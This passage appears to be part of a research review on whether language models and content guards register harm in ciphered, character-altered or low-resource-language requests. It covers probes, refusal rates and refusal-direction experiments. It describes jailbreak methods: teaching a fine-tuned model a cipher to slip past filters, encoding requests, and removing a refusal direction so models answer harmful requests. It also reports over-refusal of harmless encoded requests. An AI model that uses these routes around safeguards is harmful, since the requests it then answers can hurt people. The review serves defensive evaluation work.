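Ciphers and altered characters are easier to test than mathematics or logic because a short program can encode any request, harmful or harmless, and decode it to check that nothing was lost. Researchers have therefore run harmfulness probes directly on encoded requests. Some probes scored 0.99 or more, but a high score did not always mean that the probe had detected harm.

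### Detecting harmful cipher text in fine-tuned models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer could teach the model a cipher, then send harmful requests in the cipher that the company's filters can't decode. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CIFR for comparing ways of detecting such attacks.

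The researchers fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.1-70B. Some copies learned ordinary skills, such as answering questions about proteins. Others learned a cipher and how to answer harmful questions in it. Some ciphers replaced characters with other letters or numbers, and others hid a message in innocent-looking poetry.

Youstra and colleagues trained one linear probe on last-token activations from layer 32, pooled across eight copies of the model, four ordinary and four cipher-trained. Most of the middle layers worked about as well. They kept the training and test prompts separate, and also tested the probe on three ciphers absent from its training data. The table gives the share of harmful cipher prompts that each monitor detected.

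| Test cipher | Probe | Claude model, told to look for ciphers | Fine-tuned model checking itself | Standard moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ciphers used in training | 1.000 | 0.458–1.000 | 0.874–0.999 | 0.000 |
| Letter substitution with a new key | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| New way of hiding text in poetry | 0.993 | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.002 |
| Number-based cipher from a new family | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 |

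On the ordinary copies, the probe's accuracy was at least 0.996. The "new family" was only partly new. Youstra and colleagues describe it as another simple substitution cipher, and the training ciphers already included letter substitution and a cipher that writes characters as numbers.

A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unseen ciphers. Adding a single cipher family to the training data raised its accuracy sharply, and adding more families brought smaller gains. Youstra and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher.

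### Whether the probe detects harm or cipher use

The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, because the test gave the cipher-trained copies only harmful cipher text. A probe that flagged every cipher prompt would have scored 1.000, so the benchmark can't show whether a probe detects harm or just the presence of a cipher. Youstra and colleagues left harmless use of these copies undefined, which is defensible for a company willing to block all cipher text.

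| Prompt | Score from a probe that detects harm | Score from a probe that detects plain harm or any cipher | Included in the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmless | Low | Low | Yes |
| Plain, harmful | High | High | Yes |
| Cipher, harmful | High | High | Yes |
| Cipher, harmless | Low | High | No |

The jump in accuracy after adding one cipher family is consistent with either kind of probe. Every cipher prompt in the training data was labelled "harmful", so the simplest rule the probe could learn was that cipher text is harmful. Youstra and colleagues describe the jump as a sign of something that "adapts to the concept of ciphers".

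The Claude model may have flagged anything that looked encoded, without recognising harm. Its instructions were to treat encoded harmful content as unsafe and to choose "unsafe" whenever it was in doubt. It caught every prompt in the ciphers that look scrambled, but only 46 and 81 percent of those hidden in poetry. The probe did much better on the poetry, so it was not relying on a scrambled appearance alone. But its training data included a similar poetry cipher, and it could have learned to detect signs of that cipher.

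Another possibility is that the probe partly detects which kind of copy it is reading, since fine-tuning changes a model's activations. Every cipher-trained copy, unlike the ordinary ones, had also learned to answer harmful questions. To rule out this possibility, the researchers could have run harmless requests through the cipher-trained copies, both in plain text and in the cipher. They already had suitable material in the harmless text they used to teach each cipher.

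The poor result for plain-text training is also hard to interpret. The cipher may have pushed all the scores below the cut-off while harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. The researchers could not check this because they had no harmless cipher prompts. Tsatsos recommends resetting a probe's cut-off for each new kind of data.

### More than a hundred directions

Youstra and colleagues also tested how many directions carry the information their probe uses. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes predicted the labels almost perfectly, and scores stayed above chance until about the 300th. The researchers concluded that harm is represented in a many-dimensional subspace, so a probe that follows one direction could miss harm represented along the others.

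Harm may well involve several directions, as Zhao and colleagues and Shah and colleagues found for plain requests, but a count in the hundreds probably reflects the choice of comparison more than it reflects harm. Cipher text differs from plain text in its tokens, their frequency and their arrangement, and here the two were also run through different copies of the model. Such large differences could affect many directions. Repeating the procedure on harmful and harmless prompts in the same cipher, run through the same copy, would show how many of the directions concern harm.

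The researchers tested whether the directions affect behaviour by steering with them on one harmless prompt and one harmful prompt. Steering made no meaningful difference to the response to the harmless prompt, but strong steering made the model answer the harmful one. Adding a harmfulness direction should instead make a model refuse more, as it did when Zhao and colleagues added theirs. Strong steering may simply have disrupted refusal, and a comparison with random directions of the same size would help to show whether it had.

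### The model has to be able to read the cipher

A model can't represent the harm in a request that it can't read. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* by measuring the same probes before and after Llama-3.1-8B learned a cipher. They trained four types of probe on the model's activations for plain text. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary conversations in one of five ciphers and on explanations of how the cipher worked, and applied the probes without retraining them.

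| Kind of cipher | AUROC before the model learned it | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Characters written as numbers (two ciphers) | 0.57–0.63 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Letters rearranged within words (two ciphers) | 0.59–0.67 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Letters substituted (one cipher) | 0.57–0.62 | 0.98–0.99 |

The main probe scored 0.999 on plain text. None of these ciphers is common in pretraining text, so the model probably had to learn them during fine-tuning.

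This comparison avoids two problems with the CIFR results. AUROC measures how well a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so a probe that flagged all cipher text would have scored 0.5. The encoded text was the same before and after fine-tuning, so its length and appearance can't explain the rise. The most likely cause is the model's new ability to read the cipher.

It is less certain what the probes detected once the model could read the text. The harmful requests concerned biological weapons, while the harmless examples in the study's main biology test set came from logs of ordinary chats. If He and colleagues also used that set for the ciphers, a probe could have scored well by detecting biology rather than harm. Their probes did worse in a separate plain-text test on harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms and toxins, so subject matter does affect them. Encoding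 those prompts too would have made the cipher test more demanding.

These plain-text probes transferred well, whereas the plain-text probe in the CIFR study did not. Several differences could explain this. He and colleagues combined evidence from many tokens and all layers, while the CIFR study used one token at one layer. He and colleagues also reported AUROC, whereas the CIFR study reported detection rates at a fixed cut-off, which can fall when all the scores shift. Finally, one study fine-tuned on ordinary conversations and the other on harmful answers.

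Reading a cipher well enough for a probe to work may take a model less skill than reasoning in it. Youstra and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B, the model He and colleagues used, answered science questions poorly in a letter-substitution cipher. Larger models lost less of their plain-text ability in the cipher. A small model might therefore represent the subject of an enciphered request, and perhaps its harm, without being able to answer it usefully.

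### A near-perfect result that its researchers withdrew

Many models can already read some altered characters, so researchers can study these without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues did this to test whether four chat models still represented harm in encoded requests, even when their refusals no longer tracked it. They fitted a direction on the activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain-text requests, matched by theme, then applied it unchanged to encoded versions of the requests.

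The direction separated harmful from harmless encoded requests almost perfectly in all four models. But the researchers had fitted it on the same 200 requests in a different form, so the test included no new content. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that the models represented the harm and failed to act on it.

When Zhang and colleagues left some requests out of the fitting and tested the direction only on encoded versions of those requests, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. In every model, this was lower than the score for plain-text requests that were also left out of the fitting. They then held the amount of training data constant, found that the direction scored 0.19 to 0.38 higher on requests whose plain versions had been used to fit it, and withdrew the result.

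### How item leakage raises a score

Item leakage is the name for this problem: information about individual test items reaches the probe during training. It arises because the weights of a common linear probe are a weighted sum of its training activations. Let $h_i$ be the activation for plain request $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and let $a_i$ be a positive weight. If $h'_j$ is the activation for the encoded version of request $j$, the probe's score for it, leaving out any constant, is

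$$w \cdot h'_j \;=\; a_j\, y_j\,(h_j \cdot h'_j) \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, y_i\,(h_i \cdot h'_j)$$

The first term compares the encoded request with its own plain version. If the model can read the encoding, the two activations tend to be more alike than those of unrelated requests, so this term pushes the score towards the correct label even if nothing in the activations represents harm. Holding request $j$ out of the training data removes the first term and leaves only what the probe learned from other requests.

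The same mechanism can lower a score when near-copies have opposite labels. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), which probes for conflicts between a text and what a model has memorised, had such pairs in its data. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping both members on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56.

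Having related items on both sides of a split does not always cause leakage. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests probes that detect errors such as wrong units. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. Researchers therefore have to measure leakage in each study, which they can do by repeating the analysis with whole items held out.

### Length and unreadable encodings

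Zhang and colleagues had already found two other ways for a probe to score well without detecting harm. One was length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.654 on their requests. Encoding didn't remove this cue, because longer requests stayed longer in every encoding they used. Counting tokens instead of characters made almost no difference, even for look-alike letters, because these increase the token count by about the same factor in every request.

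A harmfulness probe could be detecting the length of requests rather than harm. An ordinary permutation test, which checks whether the real score beats scores from shuffled labels, does not rule this out, because shuffling also removes the difference in length between harmful and harmless requests. Shuffling labels only among requests of similar length is a better test because it preserves that difference.

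Zhang and colleagues also tested encodings that the model could not read. A probe's score on those can't come from harm that the model decoded, so it shows how much surface features can contribute. They took the average score on unreadable encodings, added two standard deviations, and used the result as a threshold that other encodings had to exceed. Of 15 encodings, 14 had passed the permutation test, but only two exceeded this threshold.

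But the floor could not reveal item leakage, because the researchers set it using the encodings with the least leakage and then applied it to those with the most. Leakage depends on an encoded request having an activation similar to that of its plain version, which mostly happens when the model can read the encoding.

### The same checks on two content guards

*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by an overlapping team, applied these checks in sequence to two content guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Content guards are language models trained to label a request safe or unsafe before a chat model answers it. The table shows how many of 19 encodings still seemed to give a valid probe reading after each check.

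| Check, applied cumulatively | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Permutation among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from unreadable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Requests held out of training | 3 | 4 |

A guard gives only a verdict, so the researchers couldn't ask it to restate a request. Instead, they estimated what each guard could read by testing the chat model its developers built it from. Those chat models could read only 7 and 5 of the 19 encodings. So at least 10 of the encodings that passed the ordinary test for Llama Guard, and at least 7 of those that passed for WildGuard, were probably false positives.

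One of those false positives had been the study's most striking result. On one letter-shifting cipher, a probe suggested that Llama Guard represented the harm in 77 percent of harmful requests, yet the guard blocked none of them. The underlying chat model couldn't read the cipher. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high probe reading with a block rate of exactly zero is typical of this error, even though it looks like a model ignoring harm it has recognised.

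The researchers also measured item leakage directly in the guard models. For altered characters, probes scored 0.147 to 0.238 higher on requests whose plain form was in their training data. For unreadable encodings, the difference was between −0.011 and 0.048. The highest AUROC, for Llama Guard on look-alike letters, fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when the researchers held requests out. A probe trained and tested on different plain requests scored 0.935 at the same place in the model. The original score on look-alike letters was higher than this held-out score on plain text, which is a useful warning sign of leakage.

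One finding about ignored harm remained after all the checks. In text with invisible characters between the letters, the probe flagged some harmful requests that the guards had passed as safe, about 8 in 100 for Llama Guard and 7 in 100 for WildGuard. The counts had been 17 and 23 before the researchers held requests out.

Even these smaller counts may be mostly false alarms. The researchers set the probe's cut-off so that a quarter of harmless requests in the same encoding would exceed it. WildGuard passed 29 of the 100 harmful requests. If those 29 scored no higher than harmless requests, about 7 would still exceed the cut-off, which matches the reported count. Llama Guard passed 17, so false alarms alone would give about 4. The reported count was 8, but it ranged from 2 to 16 depending on which requests the researchers held out.

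Zhang and colleagues recorded the genuine ciphers as "unmeasured", since a failed probe doesn't show that the guards represented no harm in them.

### Evidence that encoding weakens the harm signal

The remaining evidence is only a hint that altered characters weaken a model's representation of harm without removing it. In the four chat models, the direction separated unseen requests less well in encoded form than in plain text. The guards showed the same pattern, with held-out scores of about 0.77 for invisible characters and up to 0.845 for look-alike letters. The hint doesn't clearly apply to every model, because the lowest score among the chat models, 0.618, is below the 0.654 that length alone can produce.

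A lower score could also mean that the information about harm had moved to another direction in the model's activations, or that the model had only partly decoded the request. In the guard study, some of the drop may have occurred because the probes for encoded text were trained on half the requests, while the plain-text baseline was trained on four-fifths.

Zhang and colleagues did not refit their probe in the guard study because a refitted probe can use any difference between the two sets. This is less of a concern when the requests are well matched and the researcher holds out whole requests. If a refitted probe then did as well on encoded requests as on plain ones, the information about harm would probably have moved within the model's representations.

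He and colleagues' scores of 0.96 to 0.99 may be higher because their task was easier. Zhang and colleagues matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same theme and had only 100 of each, whereas He and colleagues had thousands of examples and may have compared requests about biological weapons with everyday chat. He and colleagues' models had also learned to hold conversations in the cipher, which requires a better grasp of it than restating a sentence on request. Testing those models on matched requests would show whether a model that reads an encoding fluently still represents harm, and not only subject matter.

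## What refusal rates, training stages and other languages show about how safety training is learned

Safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining, which includes code, many human languages and even encoded data. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that one reason safety-trained models answer some harmful requests in unusual forms is that they learned to read and follow such requests in pretraining but never learned to refuse them in safety training. They called this failure mismatched generalisation and warned that, unless safety training kept pace, it could be worse in larger models, which can handle still more kinds of text.

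The idea predicts where refusal will fail, but it leaves open what a model learns from the requests it is trained on. On the wording account, the model learns to refuse when it meets the words and phrasing typical of harmful requests, which an encoding removes. On the weak-signal account, the model learns to refuse when it represents a request as harmful, and all forms of text share that representation, but rare forms activate it only weakly. On the unusual-form account, the unusual form itself makes the model refuse.

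It helps to put the three into one sum. Suppose that a model refuses a request whenever

$$w + a\,h + f > t$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and $a$ is how strongly the model registers harm in a request written in this form. The term $w$ is the push towards refusal from familiar alarming wording, $f$ is the push from the form itself, and $t$ is the threshold for refusal. Losing $w$ or shrinking $a$ makes the model answer more harmful requests without changing how it treats most harmless ones. Raising $f$ makes it refuse more of both. If $f$ alone exceeds $t$, the model refuses everything, and its refusal rates can't be used to estimate $a$.

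### Refusal of altered characters

Zhang and colleagues sent four chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, in plain text and in altered alphabets. Only two of the alphabets gave usable results on more than one model: look-alike letters and the bold mathematical typeface, which the study calls "math-bold". The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Look-alike, harmful | Look-alike, harmless | Bold, harmful | Bold, harmless |
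|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 | 59 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 | 86 | 9 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 | (cannot read it) | (cannot read it) |

When requests are written in look-alike letters, the models refuse 91 to 99 percent of harmful ones, but also 30 to 99 percent of harmless ones. Judged on the harmful requests alone, the models would all seem safe and nearly identical, and Mistral would even seem to improve. The harm gap, which is the difference between the two refusal rates, falls from 0.82 to zero for Llama, from 0.79 to 0.45 for Tülu and from 0.81 to 0.61 for Qwen. Mistral's falls from 0.37 to 0.28, which could be chance.

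The models refuse too much, whereas mismatched generalisation would lead one to expect them to refuse too little. Wei and colleagues had seen a hint of this. They ran one harmless control prompt alongside each attack and noted that a model sometimes refused the control too, but a single prompt is not enough to estimate a refusal rate.

Poor decoding of the harmless requests doesn't explain the result. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the models decoded both harmless and harmful requests, and the two scores were within 0.02 in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding. The exception was Tülu on look-alike letters, which scored 0.78 on harmless requests and 0.88 on harmful ones.

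A bigger worry is that the judge model also counted replies as refusals when they only repeated the request or had nothing to do with it. Two other models labelled a sample of replies, and they put an estimated 49 and 63 percent of the judge's refusals in those categories. Leaving out replies that repeated the request barely changed the harm gaps for look-alike letters, but that doesn't remove the irrelevant replies. Some apparent refusals of requests in an unusual form may therefore be failures to engage with that form.

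Bold letters produce a different pattern, and Tülu's results match what mismatched generalisation predicts. Tülu can read the typeface perfectly, but it refuses fewer than half of the harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones. Llama refuses fewer harmful requests than it does in plain text, and four times as many harmless ones. Qwen is nearly unaffected. So encoding destroys the harm gap only for particular pairs of model and encoding.

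### The introductory sentence or the letters

Zhang and colleagues' test of the introductory sentence with unaltered text, described earlier for Llama and Qwen, covered all four models. It splits the total loss into two parts:

$$G_{\text{plain}} - G_{\text{encoded}} = (G_{\text{plain}} - G_{\text{sentence}}) + (G_{\text{sentence}} - G_{\text{encoded}})$$

$G$ is the harm gap in each condition. The results for look-alike letters, which come from a separate set of runs, are as follows.

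| Model | Harm gap, plain text | Lost to the sentence | Lost to the letters | Harm gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

As in Llama, most of Tülu's loss comes from the sentence, and the loss from the letters could be zero. Mistral's negative figure means the sentence slightly widened its harm gap, though this too is within the margin of error.

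For Llama, the sentence works almost entirely by raising refusals of harmless requests. The request that follows is in plain English, so Llama can read it normally, and all the usual evidence that it is harmless is still there. In the sum, $f$ has gone up and nothing else has changed. Llama may have learned this reaction from attacks in its safety training that opened in a similar way. Alternatively, an announcement of an encoding followed by ordinary text may look like a trick. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

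Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu-3-8B share a pretrained model, but one refuses twice as many harmless requests written in look-alike letters as the other. That difference must come from the training that followed pretraining.

### Three stages of safety training

Tülu 3's developers published a version of the model after each stage of its training, so Zhang and colleagues could track how the harm gap changed. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and a final stage of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. Refusal rates are in percent.

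| | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain, harmless | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Plain harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alike, harmful | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Look-alike, harmless | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Look-alike harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Between the first version and the last, the plain harm gap grew by 0.25 and the encoded one by 0.26, so the encoded gap's shortfall relative to the plain one barely changed. The growth in the encoded gap is unlikely to be chance (its 95 percent interval runs from 0.14 to 0.38). A benchmark of only harmful requests would not have shown this growth, because refusal of those requests fell from 99 to 94 percent.

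Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training does not repair the problem because the shortfall, measured as the plain gap minus the encoded gap, did not change. But the encoded gap rose from 36 percent of the plain gap to about 58 percent, which looks like a partial repair. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and the plain gap may have had little room left to grow.

The two gaps also grew at different times. The plain gap grew almost entirely during preference training, while two-thirds of the growth in the encoded gap came during reinforcement learning, when the plain gap hardly changed. This suggests that refusal of encoded requests doesn't simply follow refusal of plain ones. Perhaps reinforcement learning made the model better at following unusual instructions in general. With 100 requests of each kind, though, the differences between neighbouring stages are only just large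 enough to distinguish from noise.

Almost all the improvement in both forms came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Tülu's developers had added harmless examples that resemble harmful ones to reduce needless refusals, and Zhang and colleagues credit those examples for the improvement in plain text. Some of that benefit seems to have carried over to look-alike letters. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the wording account, in which training on plain text would affect only plain text. It fits the weak-signal account, but it would also fit a model that had merely become less likely to refuse text because it looks odd.

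### Requests for malicious code in words and in code

Like the attack studies described earlier, tests of malicious-code requests mostly lack harmless controls. The best-known figures come from *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 models, including ChatGPT-4 and several in the Llama family. All of these models are now several generations old.

| Kind of request | Number of requests | Average refusal rate |
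|---|---|---|
| In words, using a malicious keyword | 80 | 60.8% |
| In words, without such keywords | 102 | 28.4% |
| Complete a malicious program | 100 | 15.4% |
| Translate a malicious program into another programming language | 91 | 7.3% |

With a further 100 requests inside attack templates included, the models refused 40.4 percent of requests in natural language and 11.5 percent of those in code. For ChatGPT-4, the rates were 54 and 9 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that common safety training datasets consist almost entirely of natural language, the mismatch Wei and colleagues described.

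The effect of keywords supports the wording account, but less strongly than it appears to from the figures. Chen and colleagues sorted one pool of requests by whether they contained a keyword, so the two groups differ in what is requested as well as in wording. A description without a keyword may also fit legitimate software, so a model that answers it may have interpreted it reasonably. Testing matched harmless descriptions would have shown how much of the drop comes from real ambiguity.

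Refusals drop from words to code, but the task changes along with the notation, which was also a problem with the activation readings for code. A user who wants a program translated already has the program, which may make the request seem less harmful or just more like routine work. Completion and translation also differ from each other, even though both supply code.

Chen and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models refuse less as the input grows, which would offer another explanation because programs are longer than sentences. For each task, the percentages for six ranges of length add up to 100, so they show how the refusals were spread over the ranges, not how often the models refused within each one. In the translation task, inputs of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12 percent of the data but 22 percent of the refusals, which suggests that the models refused more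 often at that length.

Refusal rates also varied by programming language, from zero for Bash to 16 percent for Python. Chen and colleagues suspect that models understand Python better because they have seen more of it. That would fit the weak-signal account, but the programs in each language may also have done different things, which could explain some of the variation.

The 2026 review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* found that refusal rates from its 13 prompt collections can't be put on one scale because they measure different things. It also describes RedCode, a benchmark in which coding agents rejected risky instructions less often in plain language than in code. Even if code lowered refusal for the models and tasks in RMCBench, we therefore can't assume that it does so in general.

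The review contains some evidence about the cause. Training on examples from MOCHA, one of the 13 collections, raised refusals of malicious requests by up to 36 percent on similar material and up to 32 percent on other benchmarks, while preserving coding ability. So models can learn to refuse more of these requests from suitable training data, as mismatched generalisation implies. The training may also have increased needless refusals, which coding tests would not detect because they don't include harmless requests that sound malicious.

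### The refusal direction across human languages

Translating a request into another human language changes its form but not the task, so it gives a cleaner comparison than translating it into code. For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Wang and colleagues who tested harmfulness probes) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2 percent of harmful requests in English, 4 percent in German, 29 percent in Korean and 83 percent in Yoruba.

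They found a refusal direction from English prompts, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. When they removed it while the models processed each of the other languages, refusal largely disappeared. Removing directions found from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, and the models then answered around 90 percent or more of harmful requests in most languages. Adding a direction made the models refuse nearly all requests in most languages. The directions also pointed roughly the same way in all the safety-aligned languages, which explains why they were interchangeable.

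This is the strongest evidence against the idea that models learn refusal separately for each form of text. But developers may have included several of these languages in safety training, so it doesn't show that a model trained to refuse only in English will refuse in German. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds safety training data for 60 languages, cites a study in which English-only refusal training transferred unevenly.

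If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models answer so many harmful requests in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts lie too close together outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which for each prompt is

$$s = \frac{b - d}{\max(b, d)}$$

where $d$ is its average distance from prompts of its own kind and $b$ its average distance from prompts of the other kind. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups. English scored highest in all three models they measured, at 0.50 for Llama against 0.22 for German. But Yoruba scored 0.32, so by this measure Llama separates harm better in the language where it hardly refuses than in one where it nearly always does. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same reversal. Poor separation may contribute, but it can't be the main reason why refusal fails in Yoruba.

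### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the only language in that study where all the models often failed to refuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

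| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 | 88 | 92 |
| From English | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| From Belarusian | 93 | 96 | 90 | 97 |
| From Bashkir | 6 | 44 | 72 | 85 |
| From Tajik | 33 | 72 | 89 | 92 |

High figures for Bashkir and Tajik mean little by themselves, because the model answered most of those requests anyway. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining refusal each direction removed:

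$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

where $c$ is the proportion of requests answered. Removing the English direction eliminated 81 percent of what refusal there was in Bashkir and 89 percent in Tajik. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, and the Tajik direction had none on Tajik itself. Removing Bashkir's direction from Bashkir prompts even made the model answer fewer of them, which nobody has explained.

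The Tajik direction transfers poorly compared with the English one, but it clearly captures something that the languages share. Removing it raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 25 to 72 percent. By Ivanova's formula, this eliminated 63 percent of refusals, compared with 30 percent in English. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to control refusal reliably in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

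The method may partly explain the weak directions. It isolates what distinguishes prompts that trigger refusal, and there are few such prompts in a language where the model refuses about one harmful request in ten. Layer 30, which worked for English and Belarusian, may also be the wrong layer for Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction was perpendicular to the English one at that layer, but their similarity peaked at around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, the peak came earlier, at layers 20 to 25. Translation errors could also have weakened the directions, especially for Bashkir, since Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

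Removing the English refusal direction eliminates most of the little refusal that occurs in Bashkir and Tajik, so that refusal must depend on the same direction as refusal in English. Adding the direction cut the share of requests answered from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can therefore still turn this signal into a refusal to some extent in these languages, but the signal is mostly missing. Adding a refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so this result can't show that the model had recognised any harm.

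### Whether harm registers in rare languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied harmful requests, with harmless ones as controls. They grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, as a rough estimate of how much of each language was in a model's training data. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 88 percent in common languages to 79 percent in the middle group and 44 percent in the rarest. In the rarest group, the models refused an average of only 10 percent of harmless requests.

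That average leaves out a lot of detail. The table gives refusal rates in percent for harmful and then harmless requests in three of the six rarest languages.

| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86 / 1 | 73 / 14 | 67 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 / 1 | 10 / 7 | 21 / 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 / 9 | 4 / 5 | 44 / 40 |

In Swahili, Llama fails selectively, refusing fewer harmful requests and almost no harmless ones. Qwen refuses almost nothing in Amharic. In Yoruba it refuses about two in five requests, whether or not they are harmful, so its harm gap is as small as in Amharic even though it refuses ten times as many harmful requests. The Yoruba refusals look like reactions to the form of the requests, or like replies that the request wasn't understood. The study's judge also tended to label responses as refusals when they weren't.

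Aziz and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means direction from ten common languages and tested whether it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in the others. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than in the common languages, so fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction restored much of the refusal in Qwen, and rarer languages needed more of it. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the new language were often enough to correct a probe's cut-off. The weak-signal account predicts these results, with $a$ shrinking as the language gets rarer.

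Aziz and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title, that the representation is fine and only the action fails. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a direct reply, disputes this. Aziz and colleagues took their prompts from the same sources as Wang and colleagues, with harmful requests from AdvBench and similar collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, so a probe could score well from differences in topic or style. The reply replaced the harmless prompts with ones that are harder to tell from harmful ones. The AUROC then fell by 0.20 to 0.42 in rare languages, but by less than 0.04 in common ones. Much of the harm signal that seemed to survive in rare languages was therefore too coarse to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

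Limited understanding may be part of the reason. On a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing gives 25 percent, the models Aziz and colleagues tested scored between 23 and 35 percent in the four rare languages. Yet Gemma, which scored 29 percent in Swahili, refused 86 percent of harmful Swahili requests and only 1 percent of harmless ones. Telling obviously harmful requests from ordinary ones evidently takes much less command of a language than answering exam questions. Close cases probably take more, which would explain why the harder harmless prompts hurt performance most in the rarest languages.

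*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that, in most combinations of model and language it tested, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than a tenth of the English refusal signal. It treats this as strong evidence against a representation of harm common to all languages, but the evidence is weaker than that because a model can represent harm without producing a refusal signal. The study itself suggests that models encode the concepts but don't pass them on to whatever produces refusal.

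### Which account explains which results

Each account explains some results that another cannot.

| Result | Wording | Weak signal | Unusual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama refuses harmless requests in look-alike letters | No | No | Yes |
| Tülu answers many harmful requests in bold letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tülu's training widens the harm gap in plain text and look-alike letters alike | No | Yes | Partly |
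| Models refuse less when malicious keywords are absent | Yes | Partly | No |
| RMCBench models refuse less when the request contains code | Yes | Yes | No |
| The English refusal direction controls refusal in other languages | No | Yes | No |
| Refusal of harmful requests falls as languages get rarer | Partly | Yes | No |

The weak-signal account explains the most findings, and the evidence from human languages is the main reason to believe it. Refusal clearly runs through the same direction in many languages, which supports one part of the account well. The other part has less support, because the signal that feeds this direction seems to get less precise in rare languages as well as weaker, so lowering the threshold for refusal would not fully fix the problem.

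The wording account is best supported by the results on malicious code, which also have the poorest controls. It can't explain everything, since a German request contains hardly any of the English words that a model might have learned to associate with harm, but it could still explain part of the loss wherever translation removes such words. Chua and colleagues found low readings for both harm and refusal on requests in code. Those readings fit either the wording account or the weak-signal account, but not the unusual-form account, because the models answered the requests.

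Refusal triggered by a request's form appears mainly with altered characters and announced encodings. The comparison between Llama and Tülu shows that how often a model refuses this way depends on its later training. These refusals also hide the other two effects. Llama refuses 99 percent of all requests written in look-alike letters, so its refusal rate can't show whether it represents their harm fully, faintly or not at all. Zhang and colleagues' probes, when tested on requests held out of the fitting, suggest that some of the harm signal may survive even in look-alike letters.

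## Defences built on internal representations

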